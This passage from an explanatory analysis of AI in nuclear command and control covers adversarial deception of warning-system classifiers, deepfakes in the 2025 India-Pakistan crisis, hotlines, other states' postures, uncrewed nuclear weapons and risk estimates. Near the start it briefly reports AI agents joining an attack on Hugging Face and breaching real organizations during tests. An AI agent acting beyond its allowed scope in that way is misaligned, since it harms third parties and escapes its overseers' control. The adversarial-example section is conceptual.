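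*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) gives cyber reconnaissance as an example of inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts without realizing that the other will see the act as escalation. Threats of punishment cannot prevent this, because nobody has decided to escalate.

Events in 2026 suggested that an intrusion could also happen without anyone ordering it. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability, according to METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests. None of these targets was a nuclear system. But if an AI agent did enter one, the victim might struggle to tell whether the intrusion was accidental or ordered, as Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution warns in The Straits Times' *US, China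 security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The government of the country the agent came from might not know at first either.

### Deceiving the sensor

Militaries have long used decoys, but learned classifiers have an additional weakness. In training, a classifier learns a boundary between, for example, launches and harmless signals, but the training examples determine that boundary only for inputs similar to them. Someone who knows the classifier can look for a small change to an input that moves it across the boundary.

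Changes too small to notice can add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by +1 or −1 and adds the results. Random noise of 0.01 per pixel mostly cancels out, and typically shifts the total by:

0.01 × √10,000 = 1

If an attacker chooses the direction of each change to match the classifier's weights, changes of the same size shift the total by:

0.01 × 10,000 = 100

A classifier can handle ordinary noise well and still fail on an input designed to fool it. In a 2014 demonstration, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. Good calibration on ordinary launches does not protect against such inputs, because nobody designed those launches to deceive the software.

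Attacking a real warning system would be much harder. Goodfellow had the classifier and could see its outputs. An outsider would have to build a substitute and hope that whatever fooled it also fooled the real system, which sometimes happens. Testing the attack on the real system would risk exposure, and the attacker might never learn whether it had worked. The change would also have to exist in the physical world, as heat or radio waves, rather than as edited pixels.

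A missile seen from high orbit also covers only a few pixels. With 10 pixels instead of 10,000, the attacker's chosen changes shift the total by 0.1 and random noise shifts it by about 0.03, so the attacker's advantage falls from a hundredfold to about threefold. If the software examines many images in a row, the attacker has more pixels to change.

If officers wait for radar confirmation, the attacker needs a second deception that matches the first in time and place. This could be easier if a single model interprets both sensors, or if the attacker has stolen a copy of the software through an intrusion and can test deceptions against it in private.

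Few states would have a reason to fake a nuclear attack, since the victim might retaliate against them. Hiding a real attack makes more sense, for example by making a missile look harmless. A third party might want to set two rivals against each other, but it would probably have fewer ways to deceive their sensors. There is no public record of anyone spoofing a nuclear early-warning sensor.

### False reports and fabricated videos

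There is more evidence about the effects of fabricated news stories, because making one requires no access to a secret system. In December 2016 the website AWD News claimed that Israel's defence minister had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too", even though the story was inconsistent. Dawn pointed out that the headline attributed the threat to the current Israeli minister, while the text attributed it to a former one.

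Israel's defence ministry called the story entirely false the next day. A Pakistani official complained that Asif seemed to have consulted nobody, according to The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*. Pakistan's foreign ministry could have warned him that the story was a crude fake. Asif deleted the tweet in which he had responded with a nuclear threat, the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes, and there is no sign that either country's forces reacted. The Express Tribune later reported that an analyst at the security company FireEye had linked the site to an Iranian influence operation.

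A message can terrify a population without entering the system that informs a nuclear decision, as a false missile alert did in Hawaii on 13 January 2018. A state emergency worker mistook an exercise for a real attack and sent a message to phones across the islands, telling people to take shelter from a ballistic missile. The state took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, but the US military had its own sensors and confirmed within minutes that there was no missile.

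Fabricated videos circulated in May 2025 during a conflict between India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers. The two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and artillery after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. In one video, a Pakistani military spokesman, General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, seemed to admit the loss of two fighter jets. While the fighting continued, Chatterjee (2025) reported in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* that the voice was AI-generated and did not match the lip movements. According to the fact-checking site Alt News, several Indian news outlets, including The Times of India, ran the story and later removed or rewrote it.

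Another fake, identified by the Pakistani site Soch Fact Check, was a document about a radiation leak in Pakistan. On 13 May, three days after the ceasefire, a journalist asked the US State Department about reports of such leaks. The next day, the International Atomic Energy Agency denied any release, according to *Did India Strike Pakistan's Alleged Nuclear Site Kirana Hills?* (Suryavanshi, 2025). Fakes also targeted India. Months later, Pakistani users shared one in which the Indian army chief appeared to admit losing six jets and 250 soldiers, according to Dawn. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* examined another fake, of Trump, whose government had helped arrange the ceasefire.

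These fakes affected news coverage, but there is no public evidence that they changed a military decision. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) found exceptional levels of disinformation, but also that both governments tried to limit escalation and that there was less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises. McClafferty interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials, some of whom said it had been hard to tell which sources were authentic. She says disinformation could accelerate inadvertent escalation, but concludes that none occurred. Her interviewees may not know what serving leaders believed.

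Real events caused the most alarming moments. On 10 May India struck the Nur Khan airbase, close to the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear command. American officials reportedly worried that Pakistan would see this as a threat to its control of its nuclear weapons. The Pakistani military then said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that oversees the arsenal. Khawaja Asif, who was again defence minister, denied this a few hours later.

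### Could a fake start a nuclear war?

Kempkey and colleagues argue that synthetic media weaken the shared knowledge that crisis communication depends on. A fake can matter even if the leader does not believe it. If millions of voters believe a fake report that the enemy has admitted defeat, they may see stopping the war as throwing away a victory. An analysis from BASIC, a British think tank, found that governments lost control of information more during the four-day crisis of May 2025 than in past crises, which made it seem unusually intense. When fakes are common, leaders may also dismiss a true report or a sincere offer as fake.

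However, leaders of nuclear states can check fabricated media against satellites, radars, intelligence services and direct lines to other governments. A fabricated video of a missile launch would not produce a radar track. An imitation of the president's voice would not be enough to launch American missiles, because officers also require the code on the president's card.

These safeguards make it very unlikely that a fake alone could start a nuclear war. There is less reason to rely on them in the days before a nuclear decision. Asif, for example, had better channels in 2016 and did not use them. A more plausible danger is that a fake escalates a conventional war, or appears just after a real but ambiguous event, such as an explosion near a command post, when leaders have little time to check it.

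### Hotlines and authentication

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. It carried typed text, which was easier to translate accurately than speech, but like any hotline it depended on the other side answering.

On 10 May 2025 the head of Pakistan's military operations called his Indian counterpart at 9:15 a.m. Indian time. The Indian officer was reportedly in a meeting and did not pick up. According to McClafferty's chronology, they spoke at 1:15 p.m. and agreed on a ceasefire at 3:30. In between, Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, reportedly told India's foreign minister that Pakistan would accept a ceasefire, and the minister replied that the proposal had to come through the hotline. The hotline helped end the fighting and showed that the offer was official. But a hotline with a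 four-hour wait would be useless for checking a warning of missiles that could arrive in minutes.

The American line to China has a similar weakness. Chinese officials refused to answer calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. According to The Straits Times, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University said in War on the Rocks that nobody in China's system wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, over which one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The hotline would work only if duty officers could say they were investigating without waiting for their leaders.

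A recipient also has to know that a message is genuine. The error check that NORAD added in 1980 detects accidental changes, but an intruder who alters the message can also recalculate the number attached to it. Authentication prevents this by using a secret key in the calculation. If the resulting code is 128 bits long, someone without the key has a chance of guessing it of:

1 ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁹

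An attacker would do better to steal the key or take over the computer that holds it. Authentication also establishes where a message came from, not whether it is true. A warning computer that has received false data can still send an authenticated warning, and a government can lie over a secure hotline. The receiving side would still need to compare the message with data from its own sensors.

Governments could also add digital signatures to their public videos, but a missing signature would mean little unless they signed every video and people checked. An article in South Asian Voices recommends media reform, regulation of AI and more international cooperation on factual information during crises. Those measures would take years, but a leader could immediately adopt a simpler rule of not acting on an enemy's reported threat or concession until someone had confirmed it through an official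 channel.

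## Automation in the other nuclear-armed states and uncrewed delivery systems

The other nuclear-armed states publish much less about their command systems than the United States does. Outsiders depend on doctrine papers, foreign intelligence reports, satellite images and technical journals, which seldom describe the software in use. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) believes that AI in nuclear command is still limited to support work such as maintenance and monitoring, according to an article in The News on SIPRI's 2026 yearbook.

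### Russia

Russia has about 4,300 warheads, according to a Federation of American Scientists estimate cited by Breaking Defense (2025). SIPRI figures reported by Brussels Signal (2026) put 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. Many Russian missiles are in silos at known locations, so Russian planners have the same reason as American ones to launch before an attack lands. Russia's published policy allows nuclear use in response to reliable data on an approaching ballistic missile attack. A 2024 revision added data on a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the border. The president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff reportedly have communications briefcases too, but outsiders do not know whether either must confirm an order.

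A missile from the American interior takes about 30 minutes to reach Russia, and a radar there cannot detect it until perhaps 15 minutes before impact. Warning satellites can therefore roughly double the time for a decision. Russia's last Soviet-designed warning satellites failed around 2014, and it relied on radars until the first of a new series reached orbit in November 2015. It had launched five more by 2022, though observers who track their orbits think at least one has stopped working. A chain of new Voronezh radars covers the approaches to the country. Ukrainian drones damaged one at Armavir in May 2024, which showed that a conventional war can reach a nuclear warning system.

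Public statements about AI in Russia's missile forces are modest. Their commander, Sergei Karakayev, has said that robots using AI will help guard missile bases. Officers writing in *Military Thought*, the defence ministry's journal, go further and recommend software that merges intelligence, models how a battle might develop and offers commanders options, usually with a person making the decision. These are proposals by some officers, and no public document shows that such software is used in nuclear command. The best-known automation, Perimeter and the radio commands that can launch missiles without their crews, dates from the Soviet period and follows fixed rules.

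### China

For decades China planned to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating. It had a few hundred warheads at most, stored them apart from the missiles and promised never to use them first. China still makes that promise, but its forces are changing quickly. In its December 2025 report to Congress, the Pentagon estimated the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to Breaking Defense. It also judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 solid-fuel missiles into three new silo fields. SIPRI estimated that hundreds had been loaded by January 2026, according to Defence Industry Europe. Both estimates of loaded missiles are partly guesses, because satellite images show silos much better than their contents.

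The Pentagon thinks these silos support an "early warning counterstrike", in which China would launch after detecting an attack and before the first explosion. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military* quotes the Pentagon's own comparison with launch on warning. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within about 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes, about as fast as the American system on Blair's schedule. For a missile with a 30-minute flight, that leaves:

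30 − 4 = 26 minutes

In that time, large radars would have to confirm the attack, leaders would have to decide and crews would have to launch. Such a plan would require firing several long-range missiles in quick succession, which China did from a training centre in December 2024.

The Pentagon wrote only that China "probably made progress" towards this capability. Even if China has the equipment, its leaders may not have decided to rely on it. Korda (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon report's nuclear section is shorter than in earlier years because the Pentagon now concentrates on new information. The Pentagon has therefore not necessarily withdrawn older findings that the report omits.

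Launching on warning is compatible with China's no-first-use pledge only if the warning is true. If China launched after a false alarm, it would be using nuclear weapons first without meaning to. Its older posture carried almost none of this risk, because its missiles were kept without warheads and could not be launched quickly.

Authority to use China's nuclear weapons rests with the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, which Xi Jinping chairs. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites a study which concluded that the commission's orders would most likely bypass the regional commands and go to the launch units. This would save time, but fewer people would see an order before it reached those units.

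Saalman lists radars, early-warning platforms and bombers among the Chinese systems in which AI may help with situational awareness and decisions. The evidence comes from technical, media and industry reports, because official papers contain few details about nuclear command. A label such as "AI-enabled radar" could describe anything from a noise filter to software used to determine whether an attack is under way.

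Chinese scholars disagree about the effects of AI. In a 2018 report from Tsinghua University, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information about each other. But they worried about China's ability to retaliate. They wrote that AI can be dangerous without finding every mobile launcher, because weakening confidence in retaliation is enough. For example, if a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker can find and destroy 70 of them, 30 remain. If better image analysis raises the figure to 95, only five remain, and a small missile defence might stop their missiles. Leaders who expected this would feel pressure to fire early.

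The two scholars suggested attacking the enemy's sensors or deceiving its software to keep the launchers hidden. They recognized that this could make matters worse, since the other side would also find it harder to judge what was happening. Zhang Dongdong was more hopeful in 2022, and thought AI could make early warning more reliable. In 2025 Lu Chuanying warned that leaders might doubt an opaque system's conclusions in an emergency. Saalman points out that these analyses draw heavily on Western writing and American programmes. They show which dangers Chinese specialists recognize, but are weak evidence of what the Chinese military has built.

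### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan, with fewer than 200 warheads each by most estimates, have far less time than the larger powers. For a missile on an efficient path over a short distance, with gravity g at 9.8 metres per second squared, the flight time is roughly:

time = √(2 × range ÷ g)

Islamabad and Delhi are about 700 kilometres apart, for which the formula gives a missile flight time of just over six minutes. The real figure is a little higher because the formula leaves out the time the engine burns. In Blair's American schedule, the fixed steps alone take 20 minutes. As far as outsiders know, neither country has infrared warning satellites in service, and faster software would save only part of those six minutes. Launch on warning is therefore hardly practical for either, which makes it more important how ready they keep their weapons beforehand and who they have arranged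 to order their use if the leaders died.

India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, except in response to a major chemical or biological attack. Under a 2003 government statement summarized by Saalman, only a Political Council led by the prime minister can authorize their use. A second council, led by the national security adviser, gives advice and carries out orders. The cabinet's security committee also approved alternative chains of command for retaliation but did not publish who is in them.

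Pakistan has not ruled out using nuclear weapons first, because it wants them to deter India's larger conventional forces. A National Command Authority, led by the prime minister and including senior military officers, controls the weapons. A constitutional amendment of November 2025 created a separate commander for the strategic forces. The prime minister appoints this commander from the army on the army chief's recommendation. Civilians formally decide whether to use nuclear weapons in both India and Pakistan, but the military has much more influence over that decision in Pakistan.

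India and Pakistan traditionally stored warheads apart from missiles. This is a strong form of negative control because an unauthorized launch would need the cooperation of several organizations. Newer weapons weaken it. India is introducing missiles in sealed canisters, which crews can move and fire quickly and which probably need their warheads fitted in advance. Its nuclear-armed submarines have to carry their warheads on patrol. Pakistan has the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, intended for use against an advancing army. To be useful in a battle, Nasr units would need to have warheads fitted and be near the front, where they could be overrun or cut off. A leader might then feel pressure to give local commanders authority to fire. Pakistan insists that control will remain central.

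In March 2022, an Indian crew accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile during maintenance. It crossed the border and crashed in Pakistan within about seven minutes, which showed how little time there would be to assess an incoming missile. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India did not publicly acknowledge the accident until two days later. Pakistan's air defences tracked the missile, but even with better tracking they could not have determined why it had been fired.

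There is little public evidence of AI in India's or Pakistan's nuclear command. Saalman found indications that India uses AI in making missiles that can carry nuclear warheads and in managing the equipment of new warships, including nuclear vessels. A 2022 Indian defence ministry report on military AI did not contain the word "nuclear". Most of the discussion comes from retired officers and academics. There is even less evidence on Pakistan, so the lack of reports is weak evidence of what either military is doing.

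### North Korea

North Korea is the only state with a published law that provides for automatic nuclear strikes. The September 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un "all decisive powers" over the country's nuclear weapons. It also provides that if an attack endangers the command and control system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance.

38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) examines what "automatically" might mean. Kim wants to make every decision himself, but then an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing him. The article compares five ways to resolve this dilemma.

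| Model | What happens if Kim cannot give orders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Units carry out a plan he approved earlier | Nobody can adapt the plan |
| Devolution | A named successor decides | The successor could become a rival, or choose not to retaliate |
| Delegation | Commanders work out the details of an order he has already given | He may die before giving it |
| Pre-delegation | Commanders already have authority under set conditions | They may misjudge the situation |
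| Hybrid | Only some units with short-range weapons have such authority | The long-range forces still depend on Kim |

The law comes closest to the automatic model, but that model does not require a computer, since officers could carry out the plan by hand. The law also provides for a command organization, whose members Kim appoints, to assist him through "the whole course from decision concerning nuclear weapons to execution." 38 North takes this as a sign of humans in the loop, though probably people who would transmit a prepared order without reconsidering it.

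The North Korean law has a similar aim to Perimeter but a much looser trigger. Perimeter requires nuclear explosions, whereas the law requires only an attack that puts the command system "in danger", which a few conventional missiles could do. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* explains that a separate clause allows nuclear use when a nuclear or conventional strike on the leadership is imminent. The law's trigger is closer to the one in Lowther and McGiffin's American proposal, which would also set off a response before enemy warheads had landed.

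North Korea's clause on automatic nuclear retaliation comes from a 2022 law, but many news reports in May 2026 claimed that the country had written it into its constitution. ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* (2026), for example, cites the clause from the 2022 law. The constitutional change concerned delegation. Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate authority to use them to the command organization, according to a translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026). Elsewhere the same article says he "should" delegate, which would be closer to an instruction. The text of Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* again uses "can", although its headline repeats the mistake about automatic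 retaliation. North Korea put the full constitution online in November, and in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, Reddy (2026) found that it confirmed the earlier reports of Kim's increased authority.

Delegation would reduce the need for a machine, because someone else could give the launch order if Kim were dead. Kim may never use his new power to delegate, since he has often replaced his senior officers and seems to trust few of them. South Korean intelligence did not say whether any technical trigger existed, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : comment l'assassinat de Khamenei a poussé Kim Jong-un dans ses retranchements* (2026).

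Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that North Korea has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and describes exercises in which units practise authenticating orders and striking South Korean bases and ports. South Korea plans to strike North Korean launchers and leaders in a war. By the formula above, its missiles could cover the 200 kilometres from Seoul to Pyongyang in about three and a half minutes. North Korea has no known warning satellites. Weak sensors, a low threshold for launch and a plan fixed in advance are a dangerous combination even without AI. Kim has told his party to develop AI for national defence, but no public evidence connects this with nuclear command.

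### Britain, France and Israel

Britain and France each keep at least one missile submarine at sea, which spares them the pressure to launch on warning. The British prime minister and the French president decide whether to use the weapons. Each new prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of Britain's four missile submarines, who lock them in a safe on board. If an attack has destroyed the British government and left nobody authorized to give orders, the commander opens the letter. It may tell the commander to retaliate, hold fire, place the submarine under an ally's command or use his own judgment. The contents are secret, and officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The letters address the same problem as Perimeter, but without sensors or software. They work because a submarine crew can take days to make sure that the government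 has gone. Britain's missiles need no code from outside, so the crew could launch them without authority if enough of its members agreed. France has not published comparable arrangements. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and most estimates put its arsenal at about 90 warheads. It has published nothing about who may order their use, so any claim about automation there is a guess.

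### Poseidon and Burevestnik

Russia is developing two uncrewed weapons, each propelled by a small nuclear reactor, that could travel for many hours or days. President Vladimir Putin announced both in 2018 as answers to American missile defence.

Burevestnik is a Russian nuclear-powered cruise missile. A failed test led to a deadly recovery mission in the Arctic in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says Russia Successfully Tested Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Missile* (2025). On 26 October 2025, Russia's top general told Putin that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October, an average of about 930 kilometres an hour, which is roughly the speed of an airliner. Norway confirmed the launch from the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, but the distance is a Russian claim. CSIS's *Russia’s Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* reported after the test that the missile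 was not yet in service. In August 2026, The Barents Observer reported that ships and aircraft were gathering near the islands, apparently for more tests.

Poseidon is a torpedo about 20 metres long. Russia announced a test on 29 October 2025. The *Khabarovsk*, a submarine built to carry up to six, began sea trials in August 2026, according to El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine*. Published speeds range from 60 to 100 knots. At 65 knots, or 120 kilometres an hour, a journey of 10,000 kilometres would take:

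10,000 ÷ 120 ≈ 83 hours, or three and a half days

Russian specialists told the newspaper *Izvestia* that they expected the first Poseidons to be on duty before 2030, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in October. One of them, Dmitry Boltenkov, said a Poseidon could wait somewhere in the ocean and start its mission when it received a signal. William Alberque, a former NATO arms-control official, also thinks it could in theory remain at sea for long periods, according to the Greek site Gazzetta. Neither man speaks for the Russian navy. If Poseidons stay aboard the *Khabarovsk* until someone orders an attack, its crew will guard them until launch, as crews do with the missiles on other submarines.

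Neither Burevestnik nor Poseidon needs machine learning. For decades, ordinary cruise missiles have followed a stored route and corrected their position by comparing the ground below with a map. Burevestnik would have to do this for much longer, while software kept its reactor stable. Poseidon cannot use satellite navigation under water, so it would have to measure its own movements and perhaps compare the seabed with a chart. It would also have to avoid obstacles and handle faults by itself. Software that let it recognize pursuers and choose a new route would be more capable but harder to test.

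Such weapons are too slow for a surprise attack on missile silos. Yarynich argued that Perimeter lets a leader wait before launching because retaliation is assured, and his argument applies to these weapons too. The gain for Russia is probably small, though, because it already has missile submarines at sea.

### Recall and the missing crew

A ballistic missile also has no crew and cannot be recalled, but until launch it stays in a silo, vehicle or submarine, where people can inspect it and must act to fire it. Its flight lasts about half an hour, follows a path largely determined by gravity, and requires almost no onboard decisions. A long-endurance weapon can explode hours, days or even weeks after the last human action. In that time, a ceasefire could begin, or officers could discover that the warning behind the order was false.

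Time also gives faults more opportunity to occur. Suppose that in any hour a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious fault, such as a navigation error or a corrupted command. Over *n* hours the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

| Weapon | Hours without a crew | Chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile in flight | 0.5 | 0.005% |
| Burevestnik, on a flight like the 2025 test | 15 | 0.15% |
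| Poseidon, travelling 10,000 kilometres | 83 | 0.8% |
| Either weapon, waiting for 30 days | 720 | 7% |

The fault rate is invented, and most faults would cause the weapon to fail or get lost, not explode. But a lost weapon would leave a reactor and a warhead on the seabed or on another country's territory. If the weapon were waiting in peacetime, the accident would happen without anyone having decided to use nuclear weapons.

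A recall order could solve part of the problem if the weapon could receive it. Seawater absorbs radio waves, and their strength falls to about a third over a depth in metres of roughly:

250 ÷ √frequency in hertz

Seawater reduces a radio signal's amplitude to about 37 percent within less than two metres at around 20,000 hertz, in the very low frequency band that many navies use to reach submarines. At 82 hertz, which Russia has also used, the same reduction takes 28 metres. No usable radio signal would reach Russia's Poseidon torpedo at its reported operating depth of about 1,000 metres. To receive orders, it would have to come closer to the surface at intervals, trail a long antenna or listen for sound signals, and each of these could help an enemy find it. The Burevestnik cruise missile flies, so it could use a satellite link, but an enemy would try to jam the link or send false orders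 over it.

Designers would also have to decide what the weapon does when it receives no signal. If it continues, a broken link makes recall impossible. If it aborts, an enemy can stop the attack by breaking the link, and in a nuclear war the link might fail anyway. Crewed bombers face the same choice, and their traditional rule puts preventing unauthorised use first. They fly to a set point and turn back unless they receive an authenticated order to continue. An uncrewed aircraft could also follow this rule, probably more exactly, but it would have no crew to notice that an order makes no sense, deal with a fault that the designers did not foresee or land safely at an unfamiliar airfield.

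The US Air Force designed its new B-21 bomber so that it could in principle fly without a crew, but plans to fly it with one. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then ran the service's bombers and land-based missiles, said he liked having a person in the loop, particularly for nuclear missions. The American promise to keep a person involved in decisions on nuclear use would not by itself rule out an uncrewed bomber, since a president could give the order and software could fly the aircraft. A crew gives the United States one more chance to stop a mistaken attack after the order has gone out. A crew could also disobey a lawful order, so a government that distrusts its officers might prefer an uncrewed bomber.

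## Whether AI raises or lowers the risk of nuclear war, and lessons from weapons safety engineering

Nobody has measured whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely, so specialists mostly argue about which chains of events are plausible. In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, Lohn and Geist (2018) argued that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never controlled a weapon. Both had taken part in three RAND workshops in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants from AI research, nuclear security and government. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports that the participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could badly damage nuclear stability by 2040, but not on how or why.

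Geist and Lohn described three camps among workshop participants. "Complacents" thought nuclear war was too complex, and the data too sparse, for AI to change much. "Alarmists" wanted AI kept out of nuclear war altogether. "Subversionists" focused on an enemy's ability to hack or mislead the software, which could be dangerous but could also be stabilizing if it kept missiles hidden. The participants probably cared more about AI safety than most engineers do, so the workshops may have underrepresented the complacent view.

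In 2019 Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued that the danger depends on which states adopt AI, since those unsure of their ability to retaliate are the most likely to automate before the software is reliable. SIPRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020) covered both the dangers of machine learning and its possible use in verifying arms control.

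Surveys have not settled whether AI raises or lowers the risk of nuclear war. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2045 at 5 per cent, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong forecasting record) put it at 1 per cent. These estimates cover nuclear war from any cause, so they do not measure how much risk AI adds.

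### Three chains to nuclear war

Most arguments about AI and the risk of nuclear war concern one of three ways a war could start. A leader could launch by mistake in response to an attack that is not happening. A state could deliberately use nuclear weapons first because it fears losing them. Deterrence could also fail, with an attacker striking because it no longer expects retaliation.

| Outcome | Link in the chain | Evidence |
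|---|---|---|
| Mistaken launch | A machine reports a false attack | Strong: older systems did so in 1979, 1980 and 1983 |
| | Officers and the leader believe it | Mixed: people follow wrong advice in experiments, but officers have rejected every known false warning |
| | The leader fires before impact | None |
| Deliberate first use | AI can find hidden missiles, or seems able to | Partial: it helps find conventional targets |
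| | The other side doubts it could retaliate | Good: Russian and Chinese specialists describe this fear |
| | That side fires early in a crisis | None |
| Failed deterrence | Faults or intruders in AI software weaken a state's ability to retaliate | Weak: weaknesses are known in neighbouring systems |
| | An enemy learns of this and trusts what it has learned | None |
| | The enemy attacks | None |

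The last link is an assumption in every case, because no nuclear-armed state has ever attacked another with nuclear weapons. That does not make the chains impossible, but it does mean that a long, detailed story can sound more likely than it is. If a chain has four links and each has a 50 per cent chance, the whole chain has a chance of:

0.5⁴ ≈ 6 per cent

This calculation assumes that the links are independent, and a severe crisis would probably make all of them more likely at once.

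RAND's participants disagreed most about the search for hidden missiles. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included an expert on networks that learn to produce convincing fakes, thought states could use such deception to protect their launchers. Geist and Lohn point out that a tracking system only has to look effective to cause fear. They think a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that works, because a state might rely on it to attempt a disarming strike and fail, leaving the victim with some of its weapons and a strong reason to use them.

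Some historical evidence supports this fear. In the late 1980s an American project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, tried to use expert systems to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile missiles. Geist and Lohn think that Russia's worry about its mobile missiles helped persuade it to invest again in large silo-based ones. Russia would have to defend these or launch them during an attack. But Russia had other worries, including American missile defence, so this is only weak evidence of what AI has changed.

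A newer argument concerns AI outside nuclear command. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) include preventive war among the dangers of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people in every kind of mental work. If leaders believed that a rival's AGI would let it dominate them, they might attack before the rival finished it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AGI would bring such dominance, but the belief alone could prompt an attack. A preventive attack might use only conventional weapons or sabotage, however, so it would not necessarily lead to nuclear war.

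### The case that AI lowers the risk

The alternative to AI in nuclear command is old equipment and tired people, not the perfect system that opponents of AI often compare it with. Every false alarm from 1979 to 1995 happened without machine learning. An AI that filtered out most false tracks would give officers fewer chances to make a mistake. Geist and Lohn thought that an AI adviser, if proven to work, might reduce human error and help each side understand the other's actions. SpaceWar's *By 2040 artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* notes in its account of the RAND study that more accurate intelligence would also help.

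More secure communications would make both a failure of deterrence and a mistaken launch less likely. A president who is confident that orders will reach submarines after an attack has less reason to launch before one. AI could help by detecting network intruders and finding working routes for messages.

Maintenance gets little attention in this debate, but it may offer the safest gains. Suppose the satellites and the radars covering one approach are each out of service 5 per cent of the time, independently of each other. Both are working:

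0.95² ≈ 90 per cent of the time

If fault-prediction software cut each sensor's outages to 1 per cent of the time, both sensors would work 98 per cent of the time. Officers would then lack a second sensor for cross-checking 2 per cent of the time, instead of 10 per cent. If technicians kept up their normal inspections, a wrong prediction would cause little more than an unnecessary repair.

### What leaders do with the time

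Faster assessment is the benefit supporters mention most, and it can cut one risk while raising another. If software reduced the first assessment in Blair's schedule from four minutes to two, the president would have nine minutes to decide instead of seven. But the extra two would come at the start, before the radars had reported. The deadline would still be minute 17, because it depends on the missile's flight time and on how long the order takes to carry out. A president who waited for a radar report at minute 15 would still have only two minutes left. To give the president more time after the radar report, engineers would have to speed up the steps that follow the decision.

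A missile from a nearby submarine might arrive after 15 minutes, before Blair's 20 minutes of fixed steps could be completed. If automation cut those steps to 12 minutes, the president would have three minutes to decide and could now launch on warning. This could strengthen deterrence, since an attacker could no longer count on destroying the silos. It would also make a mistaken launch possible where the slower procedure had left no time for one.

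The effect of the software therefore depends on the war plan. Faster software is much safer in a country that has decided to absorb an attack before retaliating, because its leaders can use the time it saves only to check the warning, protect themselves and talk to the other side.

### How engineers made warheads safe

Weapons designers have been preventing rare nuclear disasters for longer than software developers have. In January 1961 an American B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps as it fell. A safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

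Under limits the Pentagon adopted in 1968, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion before a warhead receives its arming signals must be no more than one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime under normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a fire or crash. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons. If each had carried the maximum risk allowed in an accident, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would have been about one in 31,000. The standard therefore allows a very small margin for error, which engineers have to justify, although Hays describes the American approach to weapons safety as leaving none.

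Nobody could test a billion warheads, so engineers at Sandia National Laboratories looked for barriers that fail for different reasons. Three independent barriers that each fail once in 1,000 times would give:

0.001³ = 1 in a billion

Their design, which first entered service in 1977, uses three main principles.

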